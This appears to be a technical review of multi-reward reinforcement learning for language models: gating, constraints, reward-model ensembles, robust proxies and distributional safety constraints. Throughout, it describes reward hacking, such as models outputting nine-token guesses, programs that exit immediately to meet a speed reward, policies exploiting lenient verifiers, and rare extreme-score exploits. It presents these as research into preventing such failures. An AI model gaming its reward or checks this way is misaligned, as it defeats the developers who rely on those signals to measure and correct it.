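TAG selects the anchor reward automatically. Li and colleagues train a separate copy of the model on each reward alone for 300 steps, then measure each copy's KL divergence from the original model per generated token. The reward whose copy has the lowest divergence becomes the anchor. They then discard the copies and begin joint training from the original model.

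The idea is that exploiting a reward usually means doing something the original model almost never did. Suppose a model originally gave one fixed answer once in a million times and now gives it 5% of the time. That answer alone contributes 0.05 × ln(50,000), or about 0.54, to the KL divergence. If the original rate were once in a billion, the contribution would be 0.89. The divergence in the opposite direction would be about 0.05 in both cases, because it averages over the original model's answers, which almost never include the new one.

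In every test, the copy trained on correctness drifted least, and the copies trained on an auxiliary reward drifted 2.8 to 23 times further. But every test included a correctness reward that any developer would have picked anyway, so the experiments don't show how well the method works when the choice is unclear.

### The main experiments

Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B on hard maths problems for 500 steps. One auxiliary reward was given for answers under 200 tokens. The other was given for a negative final answer, as a stand-in for a faulty grader, although only about 5% of the problems have a negative correct answer. The table shows pass@4, the share of held-out problems that the model solves at least once in four attempts, and the mean answer length in the runs that used the length reward.

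| Training | 1.7B: brevity | Tokens | 1.7B: negative | 4B: brevity | Tokens | 4B: negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.140 | 479 | 0.140 | 0.076 | 497 | 0.076 |
| Correctness only | 0.481 | 328 | 0.481 | 0.634 | 310 | 0.634 |
| Average | 0.138 | 9 | 0.026 | 0.220 | 9 | 0.041 |
| Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.202 | 40 | 0.040 | 0.213 | 9 | 0.616 |
| Minimum | 0.142 | 9 | 0.387 | 0.219 | 9 | 0.051 |
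| Lagrangian | 0.140 | 9 | 0.035 | 0.222 | 9 | 0.040 |
| MO-GRPO | 0.151 | 9 | 0.033 | 0.217 | 9 | 0.021 |
| TAG | 0.453 | 220 | 0.494 | 0.581 | 175 | 0.632 |

A nine-token answer is just a guess. For example, when asked for the remainder when 46⁹²⁵ is divided by 21, the 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on the average answered only "1". The TAG model worked through the problem and got the correct answer, 4. TAG scored 3 to 5 percentage points lower on pass@4 than training on correctness alone, and its answers were 33% and 44% shorter.

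Two other rules each avoided collapse in one setting. Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 kept the larger model at 0.616 in the negative-answer test, but the smaller model collapsed to 0.040. Taking the minimum kept the smaller model at 0.387, but the larger one fell to 0.051. Li and colleagues also tried auxiliary weights from 0.1 to 0.5 for the smaller model in the negative-answer test. Training eventually collapsed at every weight, though later at the smaller ones. They didn't test weights below 0.1 or report a run that combined a small weight with GRPO without the division, though their own analysis gives a reason to try that combination.

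A KL penalty didn't solve the problem either. With the average reward, a coefficient of 0.01 didn't prevent the collapse, while a coefficient of 1 kept the model from learning much. These values are far apart, and the best setting may lie between them.

The Qwen runs probably exaggerate the danger of a brevity reward. They limited answers to 512 tokens, and the untrained models averaged 479 and 497, so many answers must have been cut off before finishing, which made the correctness reward unusually hard to earn at the start. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, Qwen3-30B-A3B ended at 57.9% accuracy with the average, 66.3% with TAG and 70.8% with correctness alone. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B ended between 55% and 62% with the average, at 62.7% with TAG and at 76.6% with correctness alone. In the Llama run, any reward for brevity lowered accuracy substantially, and the gate made little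 difference.

The negative-answer results are more convincing. Both Llama models and the 30-billion-parameter Qwen collapsed when trained on the average reward. The Qwen had kept up with correctness-only training for most of the run before falling to 4.4%. TAG matched or slightly beat correctness-only training every time, though a developer who knew the reward was useless could have got the same result by removing it.

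### Programs that run fast and do nothing

Li and colleagues repeated the comparison on programming problems. The primary reward was passing every test, and the first auxiliary reward was running in under 60 milliseconds. For Qwen3-1.7B, pass@4 was 0.325 when training used correctness only, 0.096 with the average and 0.355 with TAG. For Qwen3-4B, the figures were 0.593, 0.350 and 0.595. The TAG models also wrote faster programs than the models trained on correctness only, averaging 307 milliseconds versus 359 for Qwen3-1.7B and 434 versus 486 for Qwen3-4B.

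Average speed includes wrong programs, so a better measure is the share of programs that are correct and faster than a human's reference solution. TAG raised this share from 16.4% to 21.5% for the larger model but left it at about 10% for the smaller one.

In a second test, the auxiliary reward required a running time below 3 milliseconds, which no correct program achieved. Models trained on the average learned to write programs that exit immediately. Pass@4 fell to zero for the smaller model and 0.108 for the larger one. With TAG, the scores were 0.335 and 0.585, close to those from correctness-only training. These tests used only 185 held-out problems and didn't include the minimum, the 0.9 and 0.1 weighting or the Lagrangian method.

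### Was the Lagrangian method set up to fail?

Much of the Lagrangian method's collapse comes from how Li and colleagues adapted the method of Moskovitz and colleagues, so it is weaker evidence against constraints than it looks. Li and colleagues trained on correctness plus a multiplier times the auxiliary reward, and constrained the auxiliary reward to be at least 0.5. The multiplier started at 0.5 and had a step size of 0.05.

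In the negative-answer test, this floor requires half of all answers to be negative, but only about 5% of the correct answers are, so a policy that meets it must get at least 45% of the problems wrong. Moskovitz and colleagues set their thresholds at proxy points. Their best method could give a reward a negative weight once it exceeded its threshold, whereas the multiplier in this version could not fall below zero.

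In the brevity run, once short answers take over, the multiplier falls by 0.025 per update and reaches zero within about 20 updates. The model then trains on correctness alone but never recovers, and pass@4 ends at 0.140. By the time the multiplier reaches zero, the policy produces almost nothing except guesses, so training has no worked answers to reinforce. A weight that is briefly too high can therefore do lasting damage, even if the multiplier later corrects it.

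A fairer test would put the floor on correctness and maximise brevity subject to that constraint. The multiplier would then raise the weight on correctness as soon as accuracy fell below the floor. Li and colleagues don't report such a run.

### What the gate leaves to the auxiliary reward

A gate withholds the brevity bonus from wrong answers, but the bonus can still affect them. Under TAG, 55% of Qwen3-1.7B's answers were short, compared with 11% after training on correctness alone. Of all answers, 16% were short and correct, and 39% were short and wrong. The short wrong answers received no reward, but because the model can't predict which problems it will get right, learning to answer easy problems briefly probably shortens its answers to hard ones too. Accuracy on a single attempt fell from 31.0% to 28.2%.

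Dividing by the standard deviation also causes trouble when every answer is correct. If one of eight correct answers is short, TAG gives it a reward of 1 and the others 0.5. GRPO turns these rewards into an advantage of 2.65 for the short answer and −0.38 for the rest, the same as for a single correct answer among seven wrong ones, because the division cancels out the gating weight. This may partly explain why changing λ from 0.25 to 4 had little effect, with accuracy staying between 25.4% and 28.2%.

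*CONCUR* (Leng, Si et al., 2026) studies this problem in GDPO, where standardising each reward separately makes it worse. Suppose all eight answers in a group are correct and one has a length score just 0.01 below the others. That answer gets an advantage of −2.47. In a group with four correct answers that earn the full length reward and four wrong ones that earn none, each wrong answer gets −1.87. A correct answer that is very slightly too long on an easy problem is therefore penalised more than a wrong answer on a harder one.

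They trained Qwen3-4B on a mixture of maths, code, instruction following and writing, with gated length rewards for all four tasks and a gated reward-model score for writing. Dropping the gated rewards raised the maths score by 7.9 points and lowered the writing score by 5.3. An auxiliary reward can therefore still do harm when it is gated, and whether it is worth including depends on the task.

CONCUR adjusts each auxiliary reward's standardised scores within a group as little as needed to ensure that no answer ranks above one with a higher primary reward. It also gives equal scores to all answers with a perfect primary reward. For all three models tested, it did better on average over the four tasks than seven other ways of computing advantages, and better than dropping the gated rewards.

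For maths, where the primary reward is simply right or wrong, CONCUR gives long and short correct answers the same credit, so the length reward only strengthens the existing push towards correctness. TAG keeps the difference in credit between long and short correct answers, so a developer who wants shorter solutions needs something like it. The method from Leng and colleagues is better if the length reward is there for other tasks and mustn't interfere with maths.

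### When the anchor is the flawed reward

Every gate relies on the reward that opens it. TAG tries to avoid a flawed anchor by choosing the reward that causes the least drift, but Li and colleagues acknowledge that low drift doesn't prove a reward is sound. For example, training only on a judge that approves every answer teaches the model nothing, so the model doesn't drift and the judge becomes the anchor. The gate is then always open, and the remaining rewards are combined in an ordinary weighted sum.

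Another blind spot is a hack that the original model already uses often. In an experiment from *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), an automatic checker accepted 69.5% of a model's answers before reinforcement learning, but 56.2% of those were wrong. GRPO then raised the acceptance rate to 99.4%, while the share of correct answers fell from 30.5% to 2.2%.

In Li and colleagues' model, a policy that adopts one behaviour completely has a drift of −ln p, where p is how often the original model showed that behaviour. A hack that starts at 56.2% would have a drift of 0.58, compared with 1.19 for honest success that starts at 30.5%, so the method would favour the hacked reward. With that checker as the anchor, the gate would give a brevity bonus to wrong answers that the checker accepts and withhold it from any correct answers that the checker rejects.

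## How much depends on the rewards failing in different ways?

Adding a second checker helps only if it rejects some of the wrong answers that the first one accepts. Suppose two checkers each accept 10% of wrong answers, and an answer earns a reward only if both accept it. Then 1% of wrong answers earn a reward if the checkers' mistakes are independent, but 10% do if they make the same mistakes, as with a single checker. The simplest test of this idea is an ensemble of reward models that are all meant to measure the same thing.

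### What averaging can remove

Suppose each of K reward models gives an answer its true quality plus an error. If every error has variance σ² and every pair of errors has correlation ρ, the variance of the average error is

$$\sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{K}\right).$$

If five reward models each have error variance σ², their average has error variance 0.20σ² when the errors are uncorrelated and 0.68σ² when every pair of errors has a correlation of 0.6. In the second case, adding more models can't bring the variance below 0.6σ². These correlations have to be measured between the models' errors, because the scores of two good reward models are highly correlated simply because both track quality.

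*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that if a proxy is close to the true reward on the original model's answers, the gains from training on the proxy carry over to the true reward. It uses this result to explain why averaging reward models reduces hacking. But averaging can't remove errors that the reward models share, which limits how close the averaged proxy can get to the true reward.

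Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, convert the correlation ρ between the errors of K reward models into an effective number of independent models, K/(1 + (K − 1)ρ). Five reward models with an error correlation of 0.6 are worth about 1.5 independent ones. The real panel of four they tested was also worth about 1.5.

That estimate is uncertain because the errors were measured against another learned judge, not against true quality. The judge's own error enters every measurement, so if the panel members' errors are independent and all the errors, including the judge's, have variance 1, the panel's errors appear to have a correlation of 0.5. If the judge instead shares the panel's mistakes, those mistakes cancel out and the correlation looks too low. Two judges with independent errors would remove the first problem, but such judges are hard to find. On open-ended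 prompts, the scores of two judges from different model families had a rank correlation of −0.21.

Disagreement among reward models doesn't reveal the errors they share. Suppose five reward models share an error with variance 1, and each adds an independent error with variance 0.1. The variance across their scores for an answer averages only 0.08, but the error in their mean score has a variance of 1.02. If they instead share no error and each has an independent error with variance 1, the variance across their scores averages 0.8, ten times as much, but the error in their mean has a variance of only 0.2.

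### How training finds shared errors

The variance formula applies to answers from a fixed policy. Training changes the policy so that it produces more of the answers the ensemble overrates, even if they were rare at first.

For example, suppose five reward models have independent errors with variance 1, except that one answer in 100 contains a trick that all five overrate by 4 points. The correlation between two models' errors across the policy's answers is only 0.14. But if the policy is trained on the average score with a KL coefficient of 1, and answers with and without the trick are otherwise equally good, the best policy still uses the trick in 36% of its answers. If only one of the five models overrated the trick, it would raise the average score by 0.8 points, and the best policy would use it in 2.2% of its answers.

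Afrin and Shihab analyse a simpler method, which samples n answers and keeps the one with the highest average score. If the average error has variance v and tails no heavier than a normal distribution's, the average score overstates the chosen answer's quality by at most √(2v ln n) on average, apart from any constant offset for the prompt. With 32 answers and five reward models, this limit is 1.2σ when the errors have a correlation of 0 and 2.2σ when it is 0.6. The theorem also covers searches that learn from earlier scores, as long as the errors stay within the same spread. Afrin and Shihab warn that this condition can fail when training changes the policy, as it does in the trick example.

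### Three rules for an ensemble

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, repeated the gold-model experiment with open models. They trained five proxy reward models on the same data, changing only the random seed, which set the starting values of the final layer and the order of the data. To imitate disagreement between human labellers, they also ran a version with 25% of the labels flipped. They compared three rules for combining the scores:

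$$R_{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} r_i, \qquad R_{\text{worst}} = \min_i r_i, \qquad R_{\text{var}} = R_{\text{mean}} - \frac{\lambda}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\big(r_i - R_{\text{mean}}\big)^2.$$

If all five reward models give an answer 3 points, it scores 3 under every rule. If four give another answer 2 points and one gives it 7, its mean is also 3, but its worst-case score is 2. The variance of its scores is 4, so its variance-penalised score is 1 when λ is 0.5. The two answers tie under the mean, but the first ranks higher under both conservative rules.

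The worst-case rule is a constrained problem in disguise, because the lowest score is the highest floor that every reward can meet:

$$\min_i r_i(x,y) = \max_t \; t \quad \text{subject to} \quad r_i(x,y) \ge t \;\text{ for every } i.$$

Training raises t, the floor that every reward must meet, so the developer doesn't have to choose it. The Lagrangian is t + Σμᵢ(rᵢ − t). When the multipliers μᵢ add up to 1, t cancels out, leaving a weighted sum of the rewards with all the weight on the lowest one. The floor applies to each answer separately, so it is stricter than a floor on each reward's average.

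Coste and colleagues first used the reward models to pick the best of up to 12,500 answers from a policy with 1.4 billion parameters. All three rules for combining the reward models (mean, worst-case and variance-penalised) improved the final gold score over a single reward model, by up to about 30% with correct labels and up to about 75% with noisy labels. The worst-case and variance-penalised rules showed no overoptimisation, but the mean overoptimised when the labels were noisy.

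Under PPO, the two conservative rules reduced overoptimisation but did not eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 eliminated it with no notable loss in performance. With a single reward model, eliminating it took a coefficient of 0.2, which lowered the gold score considerably.

### Errors that every member shares

*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) used human preference data and more varied ensembles. At each of three model sizes, the team pretrained five T5 language models with different random seeds, which also gave each model different pretraining text. They then fine-tuned each one five times per task, making 25 reward models per task and size.

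These reward models were about equally accurate on held-out comparisons but disagreed on other answers. When two with different pretraining each picked the best of 16 answers, they picked different ones more than half the time, both for summaries of Reddit posts and for helpful dialogue.

Varying the pretraining of the reward models helped. Eisenstein and colleagues used their largest reward models to pick the best of 64 summaries, then compared it with one from the original policy. The chosen summary won 85.3% of the time with a single reward model, 87.3% with an ensemble of five that shared their pretraining, and 90% with an ensemble of five with different pretraining. An even larger reward model, trained on the same preference data, judged these comparisons. In reinforcement learning, ensembles with different pretraining also showed the fewest declines in quality.

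But they didn't stop every hack. In the dialogue data, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers were in list format. After reinforcement learning, the share rose to about 50% for three of the five individual reward models and for the ensemble. In the summarisation task, training with the ensemble doubled the length of the summaries and the amount of text copied from the post.

Eisenstein and colleagues' explanation is that reward models can extrapolate in the same wrong way when answers are unlike their training data. The conservative rules then have no disagreement to penalise. Coste and colleagues' result may be more optimistic partly because they simulated preferences with a gold model, which a similar model can imitate more easily than human judgement.

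Running several reward models also takes a lot of compute. Weight averaged reward models (WARM), which Ramé and colleagues proposed in 2024, reduce this by averaging the parameters of several fine-tuned reward models into one. According to *UMM-RM* (2025), parameter averaging makes scores on unfamiliar answers more reliable. However, Eisenstein and colleagues point out that researchers had averaged only models with the same pretraining, which varied less in their own experiments than models with different pretraining.

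### Ensembles in 2026

Ensembles have had mixed results in recent tests. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026) compared a single reward model with an ensemble of three smaller ones, combined using the variance-penalised rule. The smaller models kept the total size similar. Training used a version of GRPO that does not divide by the standard deviation. The table shows how often a larger model preferred the policy's answer to a reference answer.

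| Task | Policy | Before training | One reward model | Three smaller ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | Pythia 1B | 15.7% | 21.0% | 6.1% |
| Summaries | Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.3% | 66.9% | 59.6% |
| Summaries | Pythia 2.8B | 25.2% | 63.6% | 38.1% |
| Summaries | Qwen2.5 3B | 35.6% | 89.9% | 81.8% |
| Instructions | Qwen2.5 1.5B | 37.8% | 26.9% | 38.3% |
| Instructions | Qwen2.5 3B | 47.9% | 42.3% | 46.9% |

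The ensemble did worse than one reward model in every summarisation run. On instruction tasks it did better, but only by keeping the policy close to its starting point. Four of the six ensemble results come from single runs. Small reward models may also be too weak to correct each other's errors, but larger ones didn't improve the ensemble's result for Pythia 1B.

Ono and colleagues' own method needs only one reward model. It calculates how much the reward model's final layer would have to change to flip the sign of an answer's advantage, then reduces or reverses the influence of answers whose signs flip easily. Pythia 1B's win rate rose to 60.0%, and the two Qwen policies reached 48.6% and 50.8% on instructions. But if the reward model is confidently wrong about an answer, a small change to that layer won't flip the sign, and the answer keeps most of its influence.

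Using reward models from different companies didn't prevent reward hacking in one experiment. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a Qwen model on school maths problems. The reward was the average log-probability that four language models gave to the answer "Yes" when evaluating a solution. These were the Qwen model being trained and fixed models from Meta, Hugging Face and Mistral. Accuracy rose at first, but with longer training it fell while the reward kept rising. The average doesn't show whether all four models shared the error or only some of them became more approving.

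The rule for combining rewards may matter less than Coste and colleagues' results suggest. Afrin and Shihab used five reward models to choose among 32 answers to each of 120 school maths problems. The chosen answer was correct 10.0% of the time with the mean and 10.8% with the minimum or the variance-penalised rule, a difference well within the margin of error. The full ensemble beat single reward models by 2.8 percentage points on average. The test had little power to separate the rules because only about 3% of the answers, which came from a small model, were correct.

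### Rewards that measure different things

A developer can also add a reward for something the first one ignores, instead of measuring the same quality several times. *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (Liang, Zhang and Yang, 2026) did this with Stable Diffusion, which generates images by gradually removing noise. One reward, GenEval, checks whether the requested objects appear in the right number, colour and position. When trained on GenEval alone, the model drew the objects correctly but simplified or left out the background.

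Liang and colleagues then added HPS, a reward model trained on people's preferences between images. With both rewards, the image model kept the requested objects and produced richer scenes. The second reward weakened and delayed the hacking, but the shortcuts could still take over with long enough training, so Liang and colleagues recommend stopping early. They support this by comparing sample images, without measuring how often hacking occurred. They also found that a KL penalty only slowed the hacking. At the same reward, images from runs with and without the penalty showed similar shortcuts.

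Training the larger model on GenEval alone gave a GenEval score of 0.976. Adding HPS and a third reward for matching the prompt, with equal weights, lowered the score to 0.924. Some of that drop may come from the training data, since only a third of the prompts in the combined run were GenEval prompts.

Even this complementary pair leaves the policy free to exploit qualities that neither reward measures, which limits any finite list of rewards.

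### Training against the worst plausible reward

*Correlated Proxies* instead starts from how closely the training reward tracks the true reward. It calls a proxy reasonable if its correlation r with the true reward is positive on the reference policy's behaviour. For example, average speed is a reasonable proxy for short commutes because higher speeds usually mean shorter journeys in ordinary traffic. This correlation may not hold under a new policy, such as one that keeps cars waiting on a slip road so that motorway traffic moves faster. If commutes then take longer than under the reference policy, the new policy is reward hacking.

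Averaging reward models can raise r, the correlation between the reward and true quality. If each model's error has the same variance as true quality and is uncorrelated with it, a single model has an r of 0.71. The average of five models has an r of 0.91 if their errors are independent, but only 0.77 if each pair of errors has a correlation of 0.6.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, train the policy against the worst reward that has a given correlation with the proxy. To see how this works for a single prompt, let P be the proxy and T the true reward, both rescaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the reference policy's answers. Then

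$$T = rP + \sqrt{1-r^2}\,U,$$

where U is the part of the true reward that the proxy misses. It also has mean 0 and variance 1, and it is uncorrelated with P. The developer doesn't know U, so the method assumes that U is lowest on the answers that the new policy has made more common for reasons other than their proxy scores. The resulting worst-case average is

$$r\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[P] - \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2 - \mathbb{E}_\pi[P]^2}, \qquad \chi^2 = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\!\left[\left(\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}-1\right)^2\right].$$

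The first term is the gain that the proxy predicts, and the second is a penalty for changing the policy. The penalty is zero if each answer's probability is multiplied by a factor that rises linearly with its proxy score. An earlier method from *Correlated Proxies* subtracts a multiple of √χ², so it penalises these changes too.

The earlier example with ordinary, good and nonsense answers shows how much the form of the penalty matters. Nonsense has no true value and makes up only 1% of the reference policy's answers, but it gets the highest proxy reward, so r is only about 0.40. Under a KL penalty, the average true reward peaked at about 1.095, because probabilities rise exponentially with the proxy score and nonsense soon outpaces good answers. Under the robust objective, the best policy gives good answers 75% of the time and nonsense 25%, for an average true reward of 1.5. Despite the nonsense,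 this isn't hacking by the definition in *Correlated Proxies*, because the average is well above the starting value of 1.08.

Liu and colleagues also give a version for several component rewards. It assumes the true reward is a sum of known features with unknown, non-negative weights, and trains against the worst weights that fit the correlation. The developer doesn't have to choose the weights but must list the right features. When the true reward included features missing from training, this version lost much of its advantage.

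Tests of the general robust method covered four simulated control tasks, including traffic and pandemic policy, and one language-model task with a 70-million-parameter proxy and an 8-billion-parameter model as the true reward. The method had better worst-case returns than the method from *Correlated Proxies* and competitive true rewards. It is trained to maximise worst-case return, so the worst-case comparison favours it. A more informative test scored the traffic and pandemic policies on 1,000 random feature weightings at each of several correlations, and the robust policy had the highest average score and the lowest variance over much of the range. In the language-model task, an ensemble improved the true reward only slightly over the reference policy.

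### How would a developer know the correlation?

Liu and colleagues say there is no principled way to choose r yet. They trained with several values and kept the one with the best worst-case return, which was 0.3 for traffic, 0.9 for blood-glucose control and 0.4 for the language model. This doesn't require the true reward, but it doesn't measure the correlation either. A higher r rules out more bad possibilities, so worst-case returns calculated with different values of r aren't directly comparable.

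A developer could instead ask people to rate a sample of the reference policy's answers and calculate the correlation between their ratings and the proxy. Random errors in the ratings make the correlation look too low. If half the variance in the ratings is noise, a true correlation of 0.57 appears as 0.40, which leads to more cautious training. Errors that the raters share with the proxy are more dangerous because they make the correlation look too high.

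Rare exploits cause the same problem even with perfect ratings. In the nonsense example, a random sample of 100 answers has a 37% chance of containing no nonsense. The proxy and true rewards agree exactly on ordinary and good answers, so a sample that contains both but no nonsense gives an estimated correlation of 1. The penalty is then zero, and the best policy for the robust objective produces only nonsense.

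## What can still go wrong when every constraint is met?

A constraint limits a number, such as the average score from a harm model. A policy can meet every constraint and still get worse, because the numbers may leave out a quality that matters or hide failures on a small share of prompts. A number can also stop measuring what it measured when the developer set the limit.

### Qualities that no reward measures

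*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who values several attributes of the world and an AI system whose reward includes only some of them. The person prefers more of every attribute, and the reward rises with each one it includes, but all the attributes draw on the same limited resources.

Their example is a system that recommends online content. The person values the sum of four attributes, whose squares can add up to at most 100. The reward includes only two of them, ad revenue and engagement quality. Suppose these two start low, the other two start high, and the system raises the first two equally.

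| | Ad revenue | Engagement quality | Content diversity | Community well-being | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 16 |
| Best point | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| Highest reward | 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.14 |

The total value rises at first, then falls below its starting point. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the optimisation converges, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value. If an omitted attribute were any higher, the system could lower it slightly and spend the freed resources on an attribute that earns reward.

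A second theorem gives conditions under which optimisation eventually takes the total value below any given level. For each level, the feasible states with a total value at or above it must form a closed and bounded set. Loosely, pushing the world far enough in any direction must make it either impossible or undesirable. An omitted attribute must also be able to fall far enough to cause such a loss. The loss in the content example is limited because pushing diversity below zero would use up the squared budget instead of freeing it.

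A floor helps, but it protects only the attribute it applies to. With a floor of 5 on diversity, the system ends at 6.1 for each rewarded attribute, 5 for diversity and 0 for well-being, for a total of 17.2. A ceiling of 5 on each rewarded attribute would remove the incentive to go past the best point, but setting it requires knowing what the omitted attributes are worth.

For language models, the theorems describe the direction in which optimization pushes, but not how far a training run will go. Qualities omitted from the rewards and constraints fall only if lowering them makes room for something that earns reward. For example, a model under a tight length limit may drop caveats to leave more space for the answer, but it may keep a polite tone because that takes few extra words.

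One remedy is to keep the omitted attributes at their starting values, so that any gain in reward is a real gain. This is hard for attributes nobody has listed. A KL penalty is a crude substitute because it discourages harmless changes as well as harmful ones.

The other remedy is to keep changing the reward. At regular intervals, the person rewards the attributes that currently add the most value per unit of resources. In the example, these are ad revenue and engagement until all four attributes reach 5. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this improves the total if the system changes the world slowly enough and never wastes resources. If the system can waste resources, the only safe choice in the worst case is to switch it off immediately. In practice, developers can do the equivalent by having people regularly rate qualities that the reward leaves out.

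### Averages that hide a bad group

Suppose a safe answer scores 1 and an unsafe one 0, and the constraint requires an average of at least 0.95. The policy meets it if 5% of its answers are unsafe on every kind of prompt. It also meets it if it fails on every question about medication doses but no others, and those questions make up 5% of the data.

Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, tackle a related problem, which is that a limited sample can make a policy look safer than it is. Their method, HC-RLHF, adds a final test to Safe RLHF. It scores answers to m held-out prompts with the cost model and accepts the policy only if

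$$\bar C + t\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{m}} \le \tau,$$

where C̄ is the average cost, s is the standard deviation and τ is the threshold. For 90% confidence and a large sample, t is about 1.28. If the policy fails the test, HC-RLHF returns no model, and the developer can fall back on the original one. During training, HC-RLHF enforces a stricter limit with a larger multiple of s, so that the policy is likely to pass.

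With these settings, the method has at most a 10% chance of returning a policy whose true average cost exceeds the threshold. The proof assumes that the sample average follows a normal distribution and that prompts don't change after training.

In 30 trials with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, HC-RLHF never returned a policy that broke the limit. If the true failure rate were 10%, the chance of 30 straight successes would be about 4%, so the result supports the guarantee. But every candidate passed the final test, so the trials don't show whether the test can catch a bad policy. In single runs at five thresholds, HC-RLHF met all five and Safe RLHF missed the two strictest. Training Safe RLHF with a slightly stricter threshold might have closed that gap.

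HC-RLHF doesn't solve the medication problem, because its guarantee is also about average cost. Suppose the cost is −5 on 95% of prompts and 20 on the remaining 5%. The average is −3.75 and the standard deviation is about 5.4. With 4,000 test prompts, the upper bound is −3.64, so the policy easily passes a threshold of 0. A larger test set would only bring the bound closer to −3.75.

The threshold may also be in the wrong place. HC-RLHF trains its cost model only on comparisons, without the safe and unsafe labels that Safe RLHF uses, so a cost of zero no longer marks the boundary between safe and unsafe.

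### Constraining the whole distribution

*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) compares entire cost distributions instead of average costs. The ideal behind its method, RAD, is *first-order stochastic dominance*. The new policy meets this standard if, when each policy's answers are sorted from lowest to highest cost, its cost is no higher than the reference policy's at any position.

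Because few pairs of policies satisfy this exactly, RAD uses a softer constraint. Let Q(q) be the cost below which a share q of answers falls. RAD requires

$$\int_0^1 w(q)\,\max\big(0,\; Q_{\mathrm{ref}}(q) - Q_{\pi}(q)\big)\,dq \;\ge\; \kappa,$$

where w sets how much each position counts and κ is the required improvement. As in Safe RLHF, a Lagrange multiplier enforces the constraint.

The formula adds up the new policy's improvements at the positions where it is better but subtracts nothing where it is worse. Suppose the reference policy's cost is 0 on 90% of answers and 5 on the worst 10%, while the new policy's cost is −12 on 90% and 30 on the worst 10%. With equal weights, the left-hand side is 10.8, so the new policy meets the κ of 10 used in the experiments even though its worst answers are much worse than the reference policy's. The paper's guarantee does require such reversals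 to vanish, and the paper states that they typically approach zero as training converges.

Putting all the weight on the worst 10% of answers fixes this example because it makes the left-hand side zero. The average cost of the worst answers is called *conditional value at risk* (CVaR). Other weightings increase gradually with cost.

Chittepu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B with seven weightings and compared the results with Safe RLHF. The table's second column gives the share of answers that the cost model rated safe. The last two columns show how often GPT-4o-mini judged RAD's answer less or more harmful than Safe RLHF's on HarmBench, a set of adversarial prompts not used in training. The rest were ties.

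| Method | Rated safe | Less harmful than Safe RLHF | More harmful than Safe RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | 93% | – | – |
| RAD, equal weights | 92% | 38.0% | 39.8% |
| RAD, a single position (VaR) | 88% | 39.6% | 31.8% |
| RAD, worst answers only (CVaR) | 97% | 28.6% | 24.9% |
| RAD, linear | 94% | 34.2% | 28.9% |
| RAD, Wang | 96% | 24.7% | 25.5% |
| RAD, power | 96% | 30.4% | 20.7% |
| RAD, exponential | 96% | 28.0% | 19.9% |

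Two of the seven RAD versions gave a smaller share of safe answers than Safe RLHF, although the paper describes RAD as consistently safer. The power and exponential versions did best on HarmBench, but several of the other differences are small compared with the variation between the three training runs. The CVaR version had lower costs than Safe RLHF among its worst answers but a higher average cost, and the reward model rated it less helpful. A developer who cares most about rare, severe harms might accept that trade-off.

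RAD doesn't guarantee safety for each type of prompt either, because it sorts the costs of all answers together. If the reference policy fails only on medication questions and the new policy fails only on equally common questions about electrical wiring, their cost distributions can be identical. When developers know which types matter, a separate constraint for each is more direct, but each type then needs enough test prompts. With 200 prompts and no failures, for instance, the developer can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1.5%.

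CGPO's judges go further and check every training answer. Even this can't guarantee that the finished model will never give a bad answer, because a language model assigns some probability to every possible answer. A failure rate of one in 10,000 still means 100 bad answers in a million. Only a check on each answer before the user sees it can enforce a rule on every answer, and that check will sometimes be wrong too.

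### Rare answers with enormous scores

Averages can also hide failures when a few extremely high scores make a policy look good. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that a KL limit may not prevent this. The paper writes the training reward as the true reward plus an error. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential function.

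If the reference policy's training rewards are heavy-tailed, some policy achieves an average reward as high as one likes with a KL divergence as small as one likes. To construct it, choose a very high score t and raise the share of answers scoring above t to c/t. These answers alone contribute at least c to the average. If their original share was p, the KL divergence is roughly

$$\frac{c}{t}\,\ln\frac{c/t}{p}.$$

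The table uses c = 10. In the heavy-tailed case, a score above t originally has probability 1/t³, and in the light-tailed case e^(−t).

| Score t | New share of answers above t | KL divergence, heavy tail | KL divergence, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

If the reward distribution has a heavy tail, a policy can meet a floor of 10 on the average reward through a few extreme scores while almost all its answers stay the same. If those scores are errors, users get no benefit. With a light tail, the same gain in average reward requires a large change in the policy.

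Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models and found little sign of them. Starling 7B's scores for 16,000 answers generated by Llama 2 were roughly normal. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. Giving the highest-scoring sequence they found as 1% of answers would have raised the average reward by only about 0.02, at a KL divergence of 13.4. The search covered a tiny part of the possible sequences, so rarer exploits could still exist.

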